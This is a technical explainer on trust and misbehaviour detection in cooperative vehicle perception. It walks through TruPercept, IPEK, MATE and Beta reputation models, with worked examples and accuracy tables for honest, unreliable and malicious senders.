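| False object, no plausibility check | 0.625 | 0.2 |
| False object, check during evaluation | 0.33 | 0 |
| False object, check after fusion | 0 | 0 |

Strictly, the check should not apply here, because Hurl specifies it for unmatched boxes that contain no laser points, and a visibility of 0.3 means that this box contains some. If the box were empty, the ego vehicle's visibility would be 0 and, without the check, the false object's average would be 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

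A weakness of the averaging rule is that trust has no effect when the ego vehicle depends on a single sender for an object. The sender's trust score appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. Without the far car, the pedestrian's average would be 0.9 whether the near car's trust score was 0.9 or 0.05. Under the additive rule, the pedestrian would score 0.81 or 0.045, respectively. But that rule can also leave a real pedestrian with a low score, since a report from a newcomer with a trust score of 0.5 would bring the pedestrian's score to only 0.45.

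Next, the server updates the near car's trust score. The other two vehicles both gave its box for itself 0.9, so detection trust is 0.9. Only the far car could see the pedestrian, so trust in that box is 0.8. For the false object, it is 0. Weighting these by the near car's own scores gives

(1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0) / (1 + 0.9 + 1) = 1.62 / 2.9 = 0.56

The value in the thesis is 0.583 because it is an unweighted average that includes the near car's evaluation of its own pedestrian box. The far car's trust score rises to 0.93.

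The near car's trust score rose from 0.5 to 0.56 after it reported a false object, because its two true reports outweighed the false one. If it repeats the false report in the next frame and the ego vehicle doesn't run the plausibility check, the false object's average rises from 0.625 to 0.65. If "no match" also counted as −1 in the trust calculation, the near car's trust score would fall to 0.21. Enough true reports about other objects could still outweigh the false one, so Liu and colleagues keep a separate record for each suspicious pair of sender and object in SABER.

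### The two constructed scenarios

Hurl and colleagues tested the model on a similar scene from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The oncoming car reported the hidden pedestrian, but it also reported, with a score of 1, a false car less than 10 metres in front of the ego vehicle and heading towards it. Without the plausibility check, TruPercept detected the pedestrian but left the false car in the output with a reduced score. Running the check after fusion removed the false car and kept the pedestrian.

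The ego vehicle was therefore protected from the false car by its own laser points rather than by the trust calculation, and only because the false car was in plain view. A third car, farther away, had a clear view of the pedestrian and reported it too, so the scene does not test what happens when the ego vehicle has to rely on one other car.

In a second scenario, Hurl and colleagues tested whether trust falls when a sender starts reporting false detections. They repeated the same frame 100 times. The oncoming car sent only genuine detections for 50 frames and then added either one or three false cars to every frame. The freshness window was 50 frames.

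| Trust score at frame | 0 | 25 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious car, one false object | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Malicious car, three false objects | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Ego vehicle | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Distant honest car | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

By frame 100, the scores clearly separate the malicious car from the honest ones. But after ten frames of sending false objects, even three per frame, its trust score is still above the 0.5 that a new sender receives.

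The experiment appears to have counted an unmatched box as −1, given how far the malicious car's trust score dropped. The car also reports itself with a score of 1, so its true boxes have at least as much weight as one false box. If an unmatched box had counted as 0, a single false object could not have pushed the car's trust score below about 0.4.

Repeating one frame makes the result easy to interpret but removes most of the difficulty, because nothing moves, the honest vehicles make no new errors, and every vehicle keeps the same view. When Hurl and colleagues ran the model on their full dataset of ordinary driving, the trust scores separated good and bad senders much less clearly.

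### Central or local scoring

Hurl and colleagues argue against having each vehicle calculate trust scores for the senders around it without a server, because vehicles meet too briefly. In their paper, the average contact in the TruPercept data lasts about 15 seconds. In the thesis, Hurl gives the average as 6.25 frames, or roughly 6 to 12 seconds, and concludes that a vehicle cannot build an accurate record of its neighbours in that time.

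A separate simulation supports the point about short contacts, which is useful because traffic in a video game may not be realistic. In *Relieving the Wireless Infrastructure*, Whitbeck, Lopez and colleagues (2010) used traffic measurements from Bologna to model an hour of the city's morning traffic, with 10,333 vehicles. They counted two vehicles as in contact when less than 100 metres separated them. Half of all contacts lasted less than 25 seconds, and Whitbeck and colleagues note that vehicles in a city typically meet only once.

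A longer radio range would keep vehicles in contact for longer, but it wouldn't necessarily give them more time to check each other's boxes, because their sensors have to cover the same places. The laser scanner in the TruPercept data has a range of 80 metres, so two vehicles have to be within 160 metres of each other for their coverage to overlap.

The case against local scoring is weaker than it appears in the thesis. The TruPercept data has only about one frame per second, so a 50-frame window is eight times as long as the average contact. At ten messages per second, the window would fill in five seconds. Many of those frames would show the same few objects from nearly the same angles, so they would provide much less evidence than 50 independent reports, but they could still expose a sender that repeatedly reports a car on a visibly empty road. Local scoring cannot provide a record of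 the sender at the start of an encounter, when the ego vehicle may already need to decide whether to brake for a hidden pedestrian.

A central server can supply that record by pooling evaluations from every vehicle the sender has met. Hurl recommends such a server for this reason and adds that it could run on distributed infrastructure such as a blockchain. Hurl and colleagues could not test the idea properly because they recorded only the vehicles near the ego vehicle rather than a whole city's traffic over time.

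A server also creates problems. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) describes one scheme in which vehicles must repeatedly request reputations from a server, and another in which they may have to wait for revised scores. Some central schemes can also be manipulated through the feedback they collect. The survey gives the example of a long-serving attacker who alters other vehicles' reputations.

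A bigger obstacle is that TruPercept assumes the server can recognise a vehicle from one encounter to the next, which pseudonyms are designed to make difficult. ETSI's standard also has a central body, the Misbehaviour Authority, but it does not supply a trust score for every sender. The EU's certificate policy leaves the requirements for the reporting system to a future release.

*Trust as a Field* (2026) proposes assigning trust scores to road segments instead of relying only on scores for individual vehicles. A segment's identity stays the same when vehicles change pseudonyms, and a vehicle could get a trust estimate before it meets anyone there. But because the score describes the whole segment, the ego vehicle can't use it to choose between two conflicting senders there, and an honest car driving through a low-trust segment would receive the low score.

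### The newcomer who earns trust and then lies

TruPercept gives new senders a trust score of 0.5. This initial score is discarded as soon as the first evaluations arrive, because the sender trust formula is a plain average that doesn't account for the amount of evidence. In the second scenario, the oncoming car has a trust score of 0.81 after one honest frame, the same as after 50.

A malicious newcomer therefore needs only a few true reports to gain a good score. Hurl describes how the newcomer could then report false objects in places that no other vehicle can see but that affect where others drive. The plausibility check would let these objects through, and no other vehicle could evaluate them negatively. The freshness window would not help either, because it removes old true reports, but the score falls only if new negative evaluations arrive.

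Hurl suggests adjusting trust for the amount of experience behind it. The belief and uncertainty formulas from subjective logic do this. One supporting observation gives a projected probability of 0.67, and 50 give 0.98. Such a rule delays the influence of honest newcomers as well as malicious ones, as does the low starting score that Su and colleagues use.

Another option, used in earlier models that Hurl discusses, is to give police cars and roadside units more initial trust than ordinary cars. Other vehicles would then believe a police car as soon as it left its station, but they would also believe anyone who had taken control of its equipment.

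A longer history of reports does not solve the problem if the sender chooses its lies carefully. Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *IPEK*, considers vehicles that truthfully report potholes and light congestion to build a reputation, then lie about an accident near a school. These messages are warnings about traffic events, not 3D boxes, but TruPercept has the same weakness. In its trust formula, a correct report of a parked car far from anyone's path can offset a false report of a pedestrian directly ahead if the sender gave both the same confidence.

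IPEK scales penalties by the importance of the event. It rates the event's severity and the sensitivity of its location from 0 to 1, then calculates importance as their sum minus their product, so a severity of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.5 give an importance of 0.9. Trust grows slowly with correct reports and falls quickly after a false report of a critical event. Vehicles that witness an event score the senders locally, and a central authority combines their feedback on a server. It gives less weight to vehicles whose feedback systematically differs from that of other witnesses, which TruPercept does not do when it calculates detection trust.

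In simulations with up to 25% malicious vehicles, IPEK's false alarm rate ranged from 0.9% to 15.5%, depending on the attack. A standard reputation system based on counting good and bad feedback had rates of 7.8% to 49.7%. But IPEK took longer to detect attackers, and it failed when about a third of the vehicles colluded and falsified their feedback. Abasıkeleş-Turgut assumes that every vehicle has one lasting identity and that the central authority is always reachable, so the results do not show how IPEK would perform with changing pseudonyms.

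IPEK also partly addresses lies about hidden places. A vehicle stores the reports it receives about an event and scores their senders once it is close enough to witness the event itself. Hurl proposes something similar for TruPercept, in which vehicles would evaluate a box retroactively when the place comes into view. After passing the truck, the ego vehicle could check whether anyone was behind it. The check would come too late for its own braking decision. A real pedestrian might also have walked away by then, so the vehicle would need to allow for movement before counting an empty space as evidence of a lie.

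## How unreliable and malicious senders change detection accuracy

In the constructed scenarios, TruPercept found the hidden pedestrian and lowered the malicious car's trust score. Hurl and colleagues then ran it on ordinary city traffic and measured average precision (AP) with honest, unreliable and malicious senders. With only honest senders, adding other vehicles' detections raised AP by at most 1.6 points over the ego vehicle alone.

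### The test drives

The data comes from two drives through the city in Grand Theft Auto V, lasting about 300 and 400 seconds. It contains camera images and a point cloud, captured about once a second, from the ego vehicle and every car within 100 metres.

All the cars run the same detector, AVOD, which combines images with LiDAR and was among the leading detectors at the time. Hurl trained it on PreSIL, an earlier dataset of more than 50,000 frames from the same game. Using one detector makes the test easier than real traffic in one respect, because a score of 0.9 means the same thing from every sender.

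The recording method makes the task harder. The game can't switch viewpoints while paused, so Hurl slowed it as far as possible and recorded each car's view in turn. Objects moved between recordings, and sometimes two accurate boxes for the same car did not overlap. Hurl estimated the time gaps from the objects' true positions and speeds, then moved the boxes to compensate, except for those that matched no real object.

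A box counts as correct if its IoU with a real object is at least 0.5. The results use the three difficulty levels of KITTI, a widely used driving benchmark. "Easy" objects look large in the ego vehicle's image and are mostly unobstructed, while "moderate" and "hard" objects are smaller or more hidden. Hurl added an "all" category, which also includes completely hidden objects and extends to 140 metres ahead.

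### Three kinds of sender

The experiments use three behaviours:

- **Honest:** the sender shares AVOD's boxes unchanged, including AVOD's mistakes.
- **Unreliable:** for each box that AVOD outputs, there is a 10% chance that the sender removes it and a 10% chance that the sender adds a false box at a random position.
- **Malicious:** in every frame, 10% of the vehicles insert a false car and a false pedestrian in front of the ego vehicle.

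Only some vehicles in the unreliable scenario behave unreliably, and the published description doesn't give their proportion. The other vehicles in both scenarios are honest.

Hurl compares TruPercept with simpler rules that use no trust scores. "Believe all 1" accepts every box, merges the ones that overlap and gives every object a score of 1. "Believe all 2" gives a score of 1 to objects that at least two vehicles report and keeps the reporting vehicle's score for the rest. "Believe all 3" does the same but discards any object that only one vehicle reports, unless that vehicle is the ego vehicle. "Believe ego" keeps only the ego vehicle's boxes but raises a box's score to 1 if another vehicle reports the same object.

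The table gives AP in percent for easy objects.

| Method | Cars, honest | Cars, unreliable | Cars, malicious | Pedestrians, honest | Pedestrians, unreliable | Pedestrians, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle alone | 66.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| Believe all 1 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 13.6 | 24.8 | 22.2 | 21.7 |
| Believe all 2 | 43.6 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 67.7 | 68.6 | 65.2 |
| Believe all 3 | 45.6 | 37.7 | 41.2 | 73.3 | 70.5 | 71.0 |
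| Believe ego | 53.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 81.7 |
| TruPercept 1 (averaging) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 76.7 | 79.9 | 76.1 |
| TruPercept 2 (additive) | 57.2 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 78.6 | 81.3 | 78.0 |
| TruPercept 3 (mainly ego boxes) | 64.8 | 52.1 | 53.4 | 83.4 | 86.4 | 83.1 |

### Honest senders barely helped

With honest senders, TruPercept 3 scored 64.8% AP for easy cars, 2 points below the ego vehicle alone. Easy objects are a poor test of sharing, since the ego vehicle already has a good view of them. Sharing should help most in the "all" category, but AP there rose only from 36.3% to 36.7% for cars and from 57.3% to 58.5% for pedestrians. TruPercept 1 and 2 scored below the ego vehicle alone in every category.

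Hurl suggests two causes. The remaining misalignment can make two boxes for the same car look like two cars. Each sender also adds its own detector's false boxes, and no other vehicle can check them in places that only the sender can see. The second cause fits the precision figures, since precision fell most among the highest-scoring boxes, where false boxes lower AP the most.

### Random errors cost about as much as the attack

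For easy cars, TruPercept 3 fell by 12.7 points with unreliable senders and by 11.4 with malicious ones. Random mistakes surprisingly did slightly more damage than a targeted attack, but the gap is too small to support a strong conclusion. Malicious senders did slightly more damage to TruPercept 1, which scored 49.0% with them and 49.6% with unreliable senders.

The two scenarios also differ in how many false boxes they produce. A malicious car adds exactly two per frame, while an unreliable car adds one for every ten boxes on its list. An unreliable car with 40 boxes therefore adds about four and drops four others. Since AP does not depend on where a false box lies, the unreliable car can lower AP more than the malicious one.

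TruPercept 3 leaves the ego vehicle's own boxes in place, so most of the 11-point drop under attack must come from false cars that passed its visibility test and the plausibility check. The plausibility check removed the false car in the constructed scene because it stood in plain view. In ordinary traffic, a real car is often between the ego vehicle and the false car's position, which can be enough for the false box to pass.

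### Pedestrian accuracy hardly changed

In the tables of Hurl's thesis, pedestrian AP never fell by more than 0.6 points between the honest and malicious scenarios across the three TruPercept versions and all difficulty levels, and it rose slightly in the "all" category. These results do not support the statement by Hurl and colleagues that malicious detections lowered performance "significantly, even for pedestrians". AP for easy pedestrians does drop by 3 to 4 points, but only when the malicious scenario is compared with the unreliable one, where pedestrian AP was oddly higher than with honest senders.

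Hurl offers two explanations for that rise. Unreliable senders may have had less influence because their trust scores fell, but the average fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, which is too little to explain much. The more plausible explanation is that unreliable senders randomly removed some of AVOD's own false boxes, which are hard to reject because they tend to lie on real surfaces such as poles. The false boxes these senders added were at random positions, often in empty space, where the plausibility check works well.

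Part of the rise may also be noise. "Believe ego" never accepts another vehicle's boxes, including the false ones that attackers add, yet its AP for moderate pedestrians went from 72.1% with honest senders to 76.3% with malicious ones. Differences of about 4 points elsewhere in the results may therefore be noise too.

The pedestrian scores are also unusually high to begin with. Pedestrians score higher than cars here, whereas the best detectors on KITTI's real data in August 2019 reached 57% for easy pedestrians and 88% for easy cars. Hurl notes that all pedestrian boxes in the game have the same dimensions, which makes them easier to predict, and that the game has many trucks, buses and SUVs that a car detector can mistake for cars.

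### Why believing every sender fails

"Believe all 1" scored only 15.1% for easy cars when every sender was honest, mainly because it gives every object a score of 1, which removes the ranking that AP depends on.

Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes on a street with 20 cars. Twenty boxes are correct and have scores above 0.5, while the other 80 are false and have scores below 0.1. AP is 100% because all the correct boxes rank first. If a fusion rule changes every score to 1, the order becomes arbitrary. About one box in five is then correct at any point in the list, so AP falls to about 20%, even though the boxes haven't changed.

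Hurl's baselines allow a similar comparison on real AVOD output, where false boxes did much less harm once they had low scores. "Believe all 1" and "believe all 2" contain the same boxes, but the second restores the original scores of objects that only one vehicle reported. This raised AP for easy cars from 15.1% to 43.6%. Deleting those objects unless the ego vehicle had reported them added only another 2 points.

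"Believe ego" isolates the effect even better because it uses exactly the ego vehicle's boxes and changes only their scores. It raises a box's score to 1 when another vehicle agrees, and this lowered AP from 66.8% to 53.5%. Agreement is weak evidence here because the matching rule requires an IoU of only 0.1. Two weak or badly placed boxes can therefore count as agreement, which ranks the ego vehicle's box above a well-placed one that only the ego vehicle detected. TruPercept 1 and 2 avoid the worst of this by weighting the original scores instead of replacing them, which is why they beat all the "believe all" rules.

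### Trust scores on ordinary traffic

At the end of the runs, the average trust scores were as follows.

| Scenario | Honest vehicles | Unreliable or malicious vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.27 | – |
| Unreliable | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Malicious | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The trust model gave malicious vehicles about half the trust of honest ones, but it barely distinguished unreliable vehicles, because most of their boxes were genuine. Hurl calls this a major weakness. The table gives only averages, so it doesn't show how many honest vehicles scored below the typical malicious one. Designers would need that number before using trust scores to exclude vehicles.

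Honest vehicles also scored far lower than in the constructed scenario, where the distant honest car reached 0.97. Hurl attributes this to misalignment and the many false boxes. The trust score also depends partly on how the evaluating vehicles' detectors are configured. When Hurl discarded all boxes with detection scores below 0.1, average trust was only 0.03. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 raised it to 0.27. With the higher cut-off, a vehicle that had weakly detected an object discarded its own box and then counted the sender's correct box as unmatched.

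Under the additive rule, an honest sender with the honest average trust score of 0.27 can raise an object's score by at most 0.27, even with a perfect view and full confidence. Two malicious senders, each with the malicious average of 0.13, can add almost as much (0.26) by reporting the same false object.

### Correcting positions without adding objects

The largest improvement in the study, up to 5 points of AP, came from a much more limited use of shared detections. The ego vehicle kept its own boxes and scores but took each object's position and heading from the closest vehicle that had also detected it.

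| Objects | Ego vehicle alone | Corrected position and heading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, easy | 66.8 | 69.5 | +2.7 |
| Cars, moderate | 62.8 | 61.0 | −1.8 |
| Cars, hard | 52.1 | 54.1 | +2.0 |
| Cars, all | 36.3 | 37.8 | +1.5 |
| Pedestrians, easy | 84.2 | 89.0 | +4.8 |
| Pedestrians, moderate | 78.7 | 80.6 | +1.9 |
| Pedestrians, hard | 75.1 | 80.1 | +5.0 |
| Pedestrians, all | 57.3 | 61.0 | +3.7 |

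The method works because a slightly misplaced box can fall below the required IoU of 0.5, and a closer vehicle usually measures position better. Because the method adds no objects, false boxes from other vehicles cannot enter the list, but it would also never reveal the pedestrian behind the truck.

A malicious sender could still change the reported position of a real object. With a matching threshold of 0.1, a box for a 4-metre car matches even after a shift of 3.2 metres along its length. If the ego vehicle adopts the shifted position, it misplaces a car that it had located correctly. Hurl reports this method only for honest senders and leaves position manipulation as an open question.

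A stricter threshold would limit the shift but would also reject honest reports. When Hurl raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, TruPercept 3's AP for easy pedestrians fell from 83.4% to 72.3%, and at 0.9 it fell to 53.9%. Boxes for the same pedestrian stopped matching, so they appeared as duplicates and vehicles gave each other bad evaluations for correct reports. For cars in the "all" category, AP was slightly higher at 0.9 (37.9%) than at 0.1 (36.7%).

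### Honest reports that arrive late or in the wrong place

TruPercept's 2019 results come from one detector run on data from one video game. Newer studies use better fusion methods and some real recordings, but they confirm that honest senders can greatly reduce detection accuracy.

Delay is a common cause of errors in shared detections. At 50 km/h, a car travels 4.2 metres in 300 milliseconds, about the length of a typical car. If the receiver does not correct for this, an accurate box that is 300 milliseconds old overlaps the car too little to match it. The fused list then contains a false car, and it also omits the real one if nobody else can see it. A malicious sender who shifted the box by the same distance would give the receiver the same information.

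*CoDynTrust* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on three datasets. The table gives the AP of ordinary late fusion, in percent at an IoU of 0.5, with irregular delays that average the stated length.

| Dataset | One vehicle alone | Shared, no delay | Shared, 300 ms | Shared, 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2XSet (simulated) | 65.2 | 78.8 | 46.7 | 41.1 |
| OPV2V, Culver City (simulated) | 64.3 | 80.5 | 67.0 | 60.9 |
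| DAIR-V2X (real) | 63.5 | 60.4 | 54.0 | 50.5 |

On V2XSet, sharing raises detection accuracy by almost 14 points without delay but lowers it by more than 18 points when the delay averages 300 milliseconds. On DAIR-V2X, which pairs a real car with a roadside unit, late fusion is worse than one vehicle alone even without delay. At the stricter IoU threshold of 0.7, that gap widens to 12 points.

Xu and colleagues' CoDynTrust shares feature maps instead of bounding boxes. It estimates each object's speed from two earlier frames, moves the features to where the object should be now, and multiplies them by a trust weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the detector's confidence and estimated uncertainty, and shrinks as the data gets older. "Trust" here applies to a region of one message and does not measure the sender's honesty.

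With a 300-millisecond delay, CoDynTrust reached 86.4% on V2XSet and 74.8% on DAIR-V2X. The trust weights contributed little to these results. For late data, correcting an object's position matters much more than reducing trust in it. In a test on DAIR-V2X that added the components one at a time, a version with motion correction but no trust weights already reached 74.2%. Adding uncertainty estimates and trust weights raised this to 74.7%, and a new fusion module added the last 0.1 points.

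Errors in the sender's own position and heading (its pose) have a similar effect to delay. *CauseCollab* (2026) tests late fusion on the simulated OPV2V data with increasingly large random pose errors. Pose errors are normally given in metres for position and degrees for heading.

| Standard deviation of pose error | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP at IoU 0.5 | 94.3 | 84.8 | 56.3 | 43.7 |

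Adding more senders does not necessarily reduce these errors. In the simulations in *Fusion or Confusion?* (2026), a larger share of connected vehicles helped the ego vehicle detect more objects but also increased the position error of the objects it detected correctly. Matching reports to objects also created "ghosts", which the study defines as detections with no real object within 5 metres. In *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), satellite positioning error alone made the ego vehicle report about one more object on average than it would have with perfect data.

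In TruPercept, Hurl and colleagues expected several detectors to make fewer errors than one, as happens when models with independent errors vote on the same input. This assumption is weaker for vehicles on a road, because they have different inputs and must first agree on where objects are.

### Sharing between two real cars

A better method of merging detections can make sharing between honest vehicles clearly worthwhile. In *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning*, Redmill and Srinivasan (2025) tested late fusion on V2V4Real, a dataset that two connected cars recorded around Columbus, Ohio.

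In this system, a detector estimates a box and the likely error of each part of it. When two boxes match, the receiver averages them, giving more weight to the one with the smaller estimated error. The weight is one divided by the variance, so if one car's position estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and the other's has 0.4, the weights are 80% and 20%. The receiver then deletes boxes whose remaining uncertainty is large compared with their size.

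The table gives AP in percent. In the delayed condition, the other car's data is one frame old.

| | All distances, IoU 0.5 | All distances, IoU 0.7 | Within 30 m, IoU 0.7 | 50–100 m, IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car alone | 48.6 | 32.7 | 52.2 | 4.7 |
| Two cars, no delay | 70.2 | 39.7 | 46.6 | 34.3 |
| Two cars, one frame late | 63.3 | 33.9 | 43.1 | 16.3 |

In V2V4Real, sharing raised AP by almost 22 points at an IoU of 0.5, far more than in TruPercept. The two studies used different data and detectors, so their results are only roughly comparable, but V2V4Real has only one other car that can add false boxes, and most of the gain comes from distant objects that the ego vehicle could hardly detect by itself.

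Within 30 metres, sharing made precise localisation worse. AP at an IoU of 0.7 fell from 52.2% to 46.6%, and to 43.1% when the data was one frame late. Redmill and Srinivasan think the ego vehicle already locates nearby objects well and the other car's estimate can pull the box out of position. One frame of delay also removed most of the overall gain at that IoU, leaving AP at 33.9%, compared with 32.7% for one car alone. A receiver would do better to give the other car's detections little weight for nearby objects it can see clearly, and more weight for distant or hidden ones.

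The weighting also depends on senders reporting their error estimates honestly. A sender that claims a tiny variance would dominate the average, so the system needs to check senders before it merges their boxes.

### Altered reports in simulation

Redmill and Srinivasan tested such a check in the driving simulator CARLA, not on the V2V4Real recordings. Each sender transmits its boxes and the area it can see is empty. The ego vehicle looks for places where one sender reports an object and another reports empty road, and compares the boxes with its own view. A new sender starts with a trust score of 0.7. Contradictions lower the score, and the ego vehicle permanently ignores a sender whose score falls below 0.5.

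In one test, a connected car at a T-junction kept reporting a nonexistent vehicle in a place hidden from the ego vehicle. An honest car first contradicted the report about 6.3 seconds into the run, and the ego vehicle excluded the attacker at about 7 seconds. The exclusion depended on the honest car's view. When Redmill and Srinivasan lowered the exclusion threshold to 0.3, a passing vehicle blocked that view before the attacker's score had fallen far enough, and the score temporarily recovered. Honest cars also sometimes contradicted one another, probably because their detectors made mistakes in the busy junction.

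Redmill and Srinivasan say that one honest observer is enough to expose a sender that reports a nonexistent vehicle, but that exposing a sender that omits a real one would take at least two honest observers with overlapping views. They did not test omissions.

In another test, a sender reported its own pose incorrectly, which shifted all its boxes. Position errors below 0.4 metres in each direction, combined with heading errors below 10 degrees, usually went unnoticed. The resulting shifts, which Redmill and Srinivasan call minor, can be minor only for objects close to the sender. At 26 metres, the distance between the oncoming car and the pedestrian in the earlier example, a 10-degree error moves a box by about 4.5 metres.

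Redmill and Srinivasan measured whether the ego vehicle flagged the sender, but did not report AP under attack. In the pose-error test in *CauseCollab*, errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 lowered AP from 94.3% to 56.3%, which suggests how much unnoticed errors could reduce accuracy. The set-ups differ, but an error can evidently be too small for a consistency check to flag and still large enough to make the fused boxes inaccurate.

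### Networks that learn to rely on messages

A neural network can learn from examples how much to rely on received messages, instead of applying a fixed fusion rule. What it learns depends on the quality of the messages in its training data. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (Ostendorf, Reiher and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a detector that combines camera images with object data received by radio.

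The messages simulate vehicles broadcasting their own position and motion, so they are not strictly shared detections. Ostendorf and colleagues generated them from the true object positions in nuScenes, a dataset of real driving, and added controlled errors. They measured the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1 and combines AP with errors in properties such as position, size, heading and speed.

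| Training | NDS with accurate messages | NDS with the heaviest errors |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only, no messages | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Perfect messages | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Messages with small errors | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Messages with large errors | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The network trained on perfect messages could detect objects from the messages alone, so training did little to make it use its cameras. Its score fell to 0.02 under the heaviest errors, which had standard deviations of 1.5 metres and about 17 degrees and were applied to each object and again to the whole scene, even though its cameras still worked and could have supported a score of 0.39.

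Training with errors fixed most of this but lowered the score when messages were accurate. The network trained on large errors scored 0.53 in the worst case and only 0.64 with accurate messages. During training, each message also included the standard deviation of its error, though not the error itself, so the network could learn to rely less on imprecise senders. Ostendorf and colleagues tested random errors, not lies, and the standard deviation was always correct in their experiments. A malicious sender could attach a very small standard deviation to a false object.

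Missing messages also lowered accuracy. One network trained with messages from every vehicle that could carry a radio scored 0.69 when all of them transmitted. When only a quarter did, it scored 0.34, lower than the camera alone, as though a missing message meant an empty road. Randomly removing 25% of the messages during training raised the 0.34 to 0.44. The drop matters for the first years of deployment, when most cars will have no radio. It also means that a sender can lower accuracy by leaving out an object that the ego vehicle's own cameras can see.

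## Trust as a probability, and the sender who lies about one object

TruPercept gives a sender the same trust score after one true report as after fifty, because its score is a plain average. Newer trust models keep a probability distribution for each sender, which also records how much evidence there is. They usually use the Beta distribution, whose two parameters work as running counts of good and bad evidence.

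### Counting good and bad evidence

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed the method for online marketplaces such as eBay. If a seller has *r* good ratings and *s* bad ones, the parameters are α = *r* + 1 and β = *s* + 1. The seller's trust is the mean of the distribution:

trust = α / (α + β)

A seller with seven good ratings and one bad one has the distribution Beta(8, 2), and its mean gives a trust of 0.8. A newcomer starts at Beta(1, 1), with a trust of 0.5. These means are the same as the projected probabilities in subjective logic. The standard deviation serves the same purpose as the uncertainty value, since it shrinks as evidence comes in.

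| Evidence | Distribution | Trust | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 19 good, 19 bad | Beta(20, 20) | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 7 good, 1 bad | Beta(8, 2) | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| 70 good, 10 bad | Beta(71, 11) | 0.87 | 0.04 |

Updating is simple because new evidence adds to the counts. The evidence can be fractional, so a partly satisfactory deal can add 0.5 to each count.

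To let a reputation change, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding new evidence. With a factor of 0.9, a seller's unbroken run of good ratings never adds up to more than 10, because at 10 each update removes as much as a new rating adds. Trust therefore levels off at 11/12, or about 0.92.

### How MATE scores senders and objects

Hallyburton and Pajic treat trust as a hidden quantity that can change over time and must be inferred from the senders' data. Their Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE) keeps one Beta distribution for each sender and one for each track. In each frame, it compares what a sender reported with what that sender should have been able to see.

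The comparison needs a map of each sender's field of view, which MATE gets by ray tracing. Viewed from above, a LiDAR scan gives the distance to the farthest reflection in each direction. MATE counts the space up to that distance as visible and the space beyond it as hidden.

Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation*, found that no more than 150 false laser points, a tiny fraction of a scan, could stretch this map into areas the sensor cannot see. In the scene with the parked truck, the ego vehicle's failure to detect the pedestrian would then count as evidence that no pedestrian is there, and it would count against the honest car that reported one.

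Hallyburton and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate the visible area from both normal and attacked scans. They run it several times on each scan with different parts of the network randomly switched off. Its outputs vary more when the scan contains a kind of attack it wasn't trained on, so the system can use high variation as a warning.

**Pseudomeasurements.** No sensor measures trust directly, so MATE turns each comparison into a "pseudomeasurement" of it. A pseudomeasurement has a value from 0 to 1, which is the evidence, and a confidence from 0 to 1, which is its weight. The Beta parameters then change as follows:

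new α = α + sum of (confidence × value)

new β = β + sum of (confidence × (1 − value))

Suppose cars A, B and C all have a clear view of the same stretch of road. All three report a parked van, and C also reports a cyclist who does not exist. Trust in every car and every object starts at Beta(1, 1).

MATE updates the objects first. Each car that should see an object contributes a value of 1 if it reported the object and 0 if it didn't, with a confidence equal to the trust in that car, here 0.5. Three cars reported the van, so its distribution becomes Beta(2.5, 1) and its trust 0.71. One car reported the cyclist and two didn't, so its distribution becomes Beta(1.5, 2) and its trust 0.43.

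MATE then updates its trust in the senders. The value is the trust in an object if the car reported it, and one minus that trust if the car should have seen the object but didn't report it. Cars A and B therefore get 0.71 for the van and 0.57 for leaving out the cyclist, while C gets 0.71 for the van and 0.43 for reporting the cyclist. The confidence depends on how certain MATE is about the object. If we assume full confidence to keep the arithmetic short, trust in A and B rises to 0.57 and trust in C to 0.54.

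In the next frame, the reports from A and B have slightly more weight than C's. Trust in the cyclist falls to 0.39 and trust in the van rises to 0.81. The two updates keep alternating, so better estimates of the objects improve the estimates of the senders, and vice versa.

A weakness of the first step is that it counts C's own report as evidence for the cyclist. Excluding the report would have lowered the cyclist's trust after one frame from 0.43 to 0.33 and made the report look worse.

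MATE gives contradictions more weight than agreements, so trust falls faster than it rises. SABER uses a similar rule with an adjustable penalty. Without the penalty, a value of 0.2 adds 0.1 to α (good evidence) and 0.4 to β (bad evidence). With a penalty of 3, it adds 0.15 and 1.8, which raises the ratio of bad to good evidence from 4 to 12.

Both parameters also drift back towards their starting values, much as in the forgetting scheme for online sellers. If MATE can't check a sender for a while, its trust in that sender gradually returns to the level it gives a new one. A car with a repaired sensor can regain trust this way, and so can a malicious sender that stops lying for long enough.

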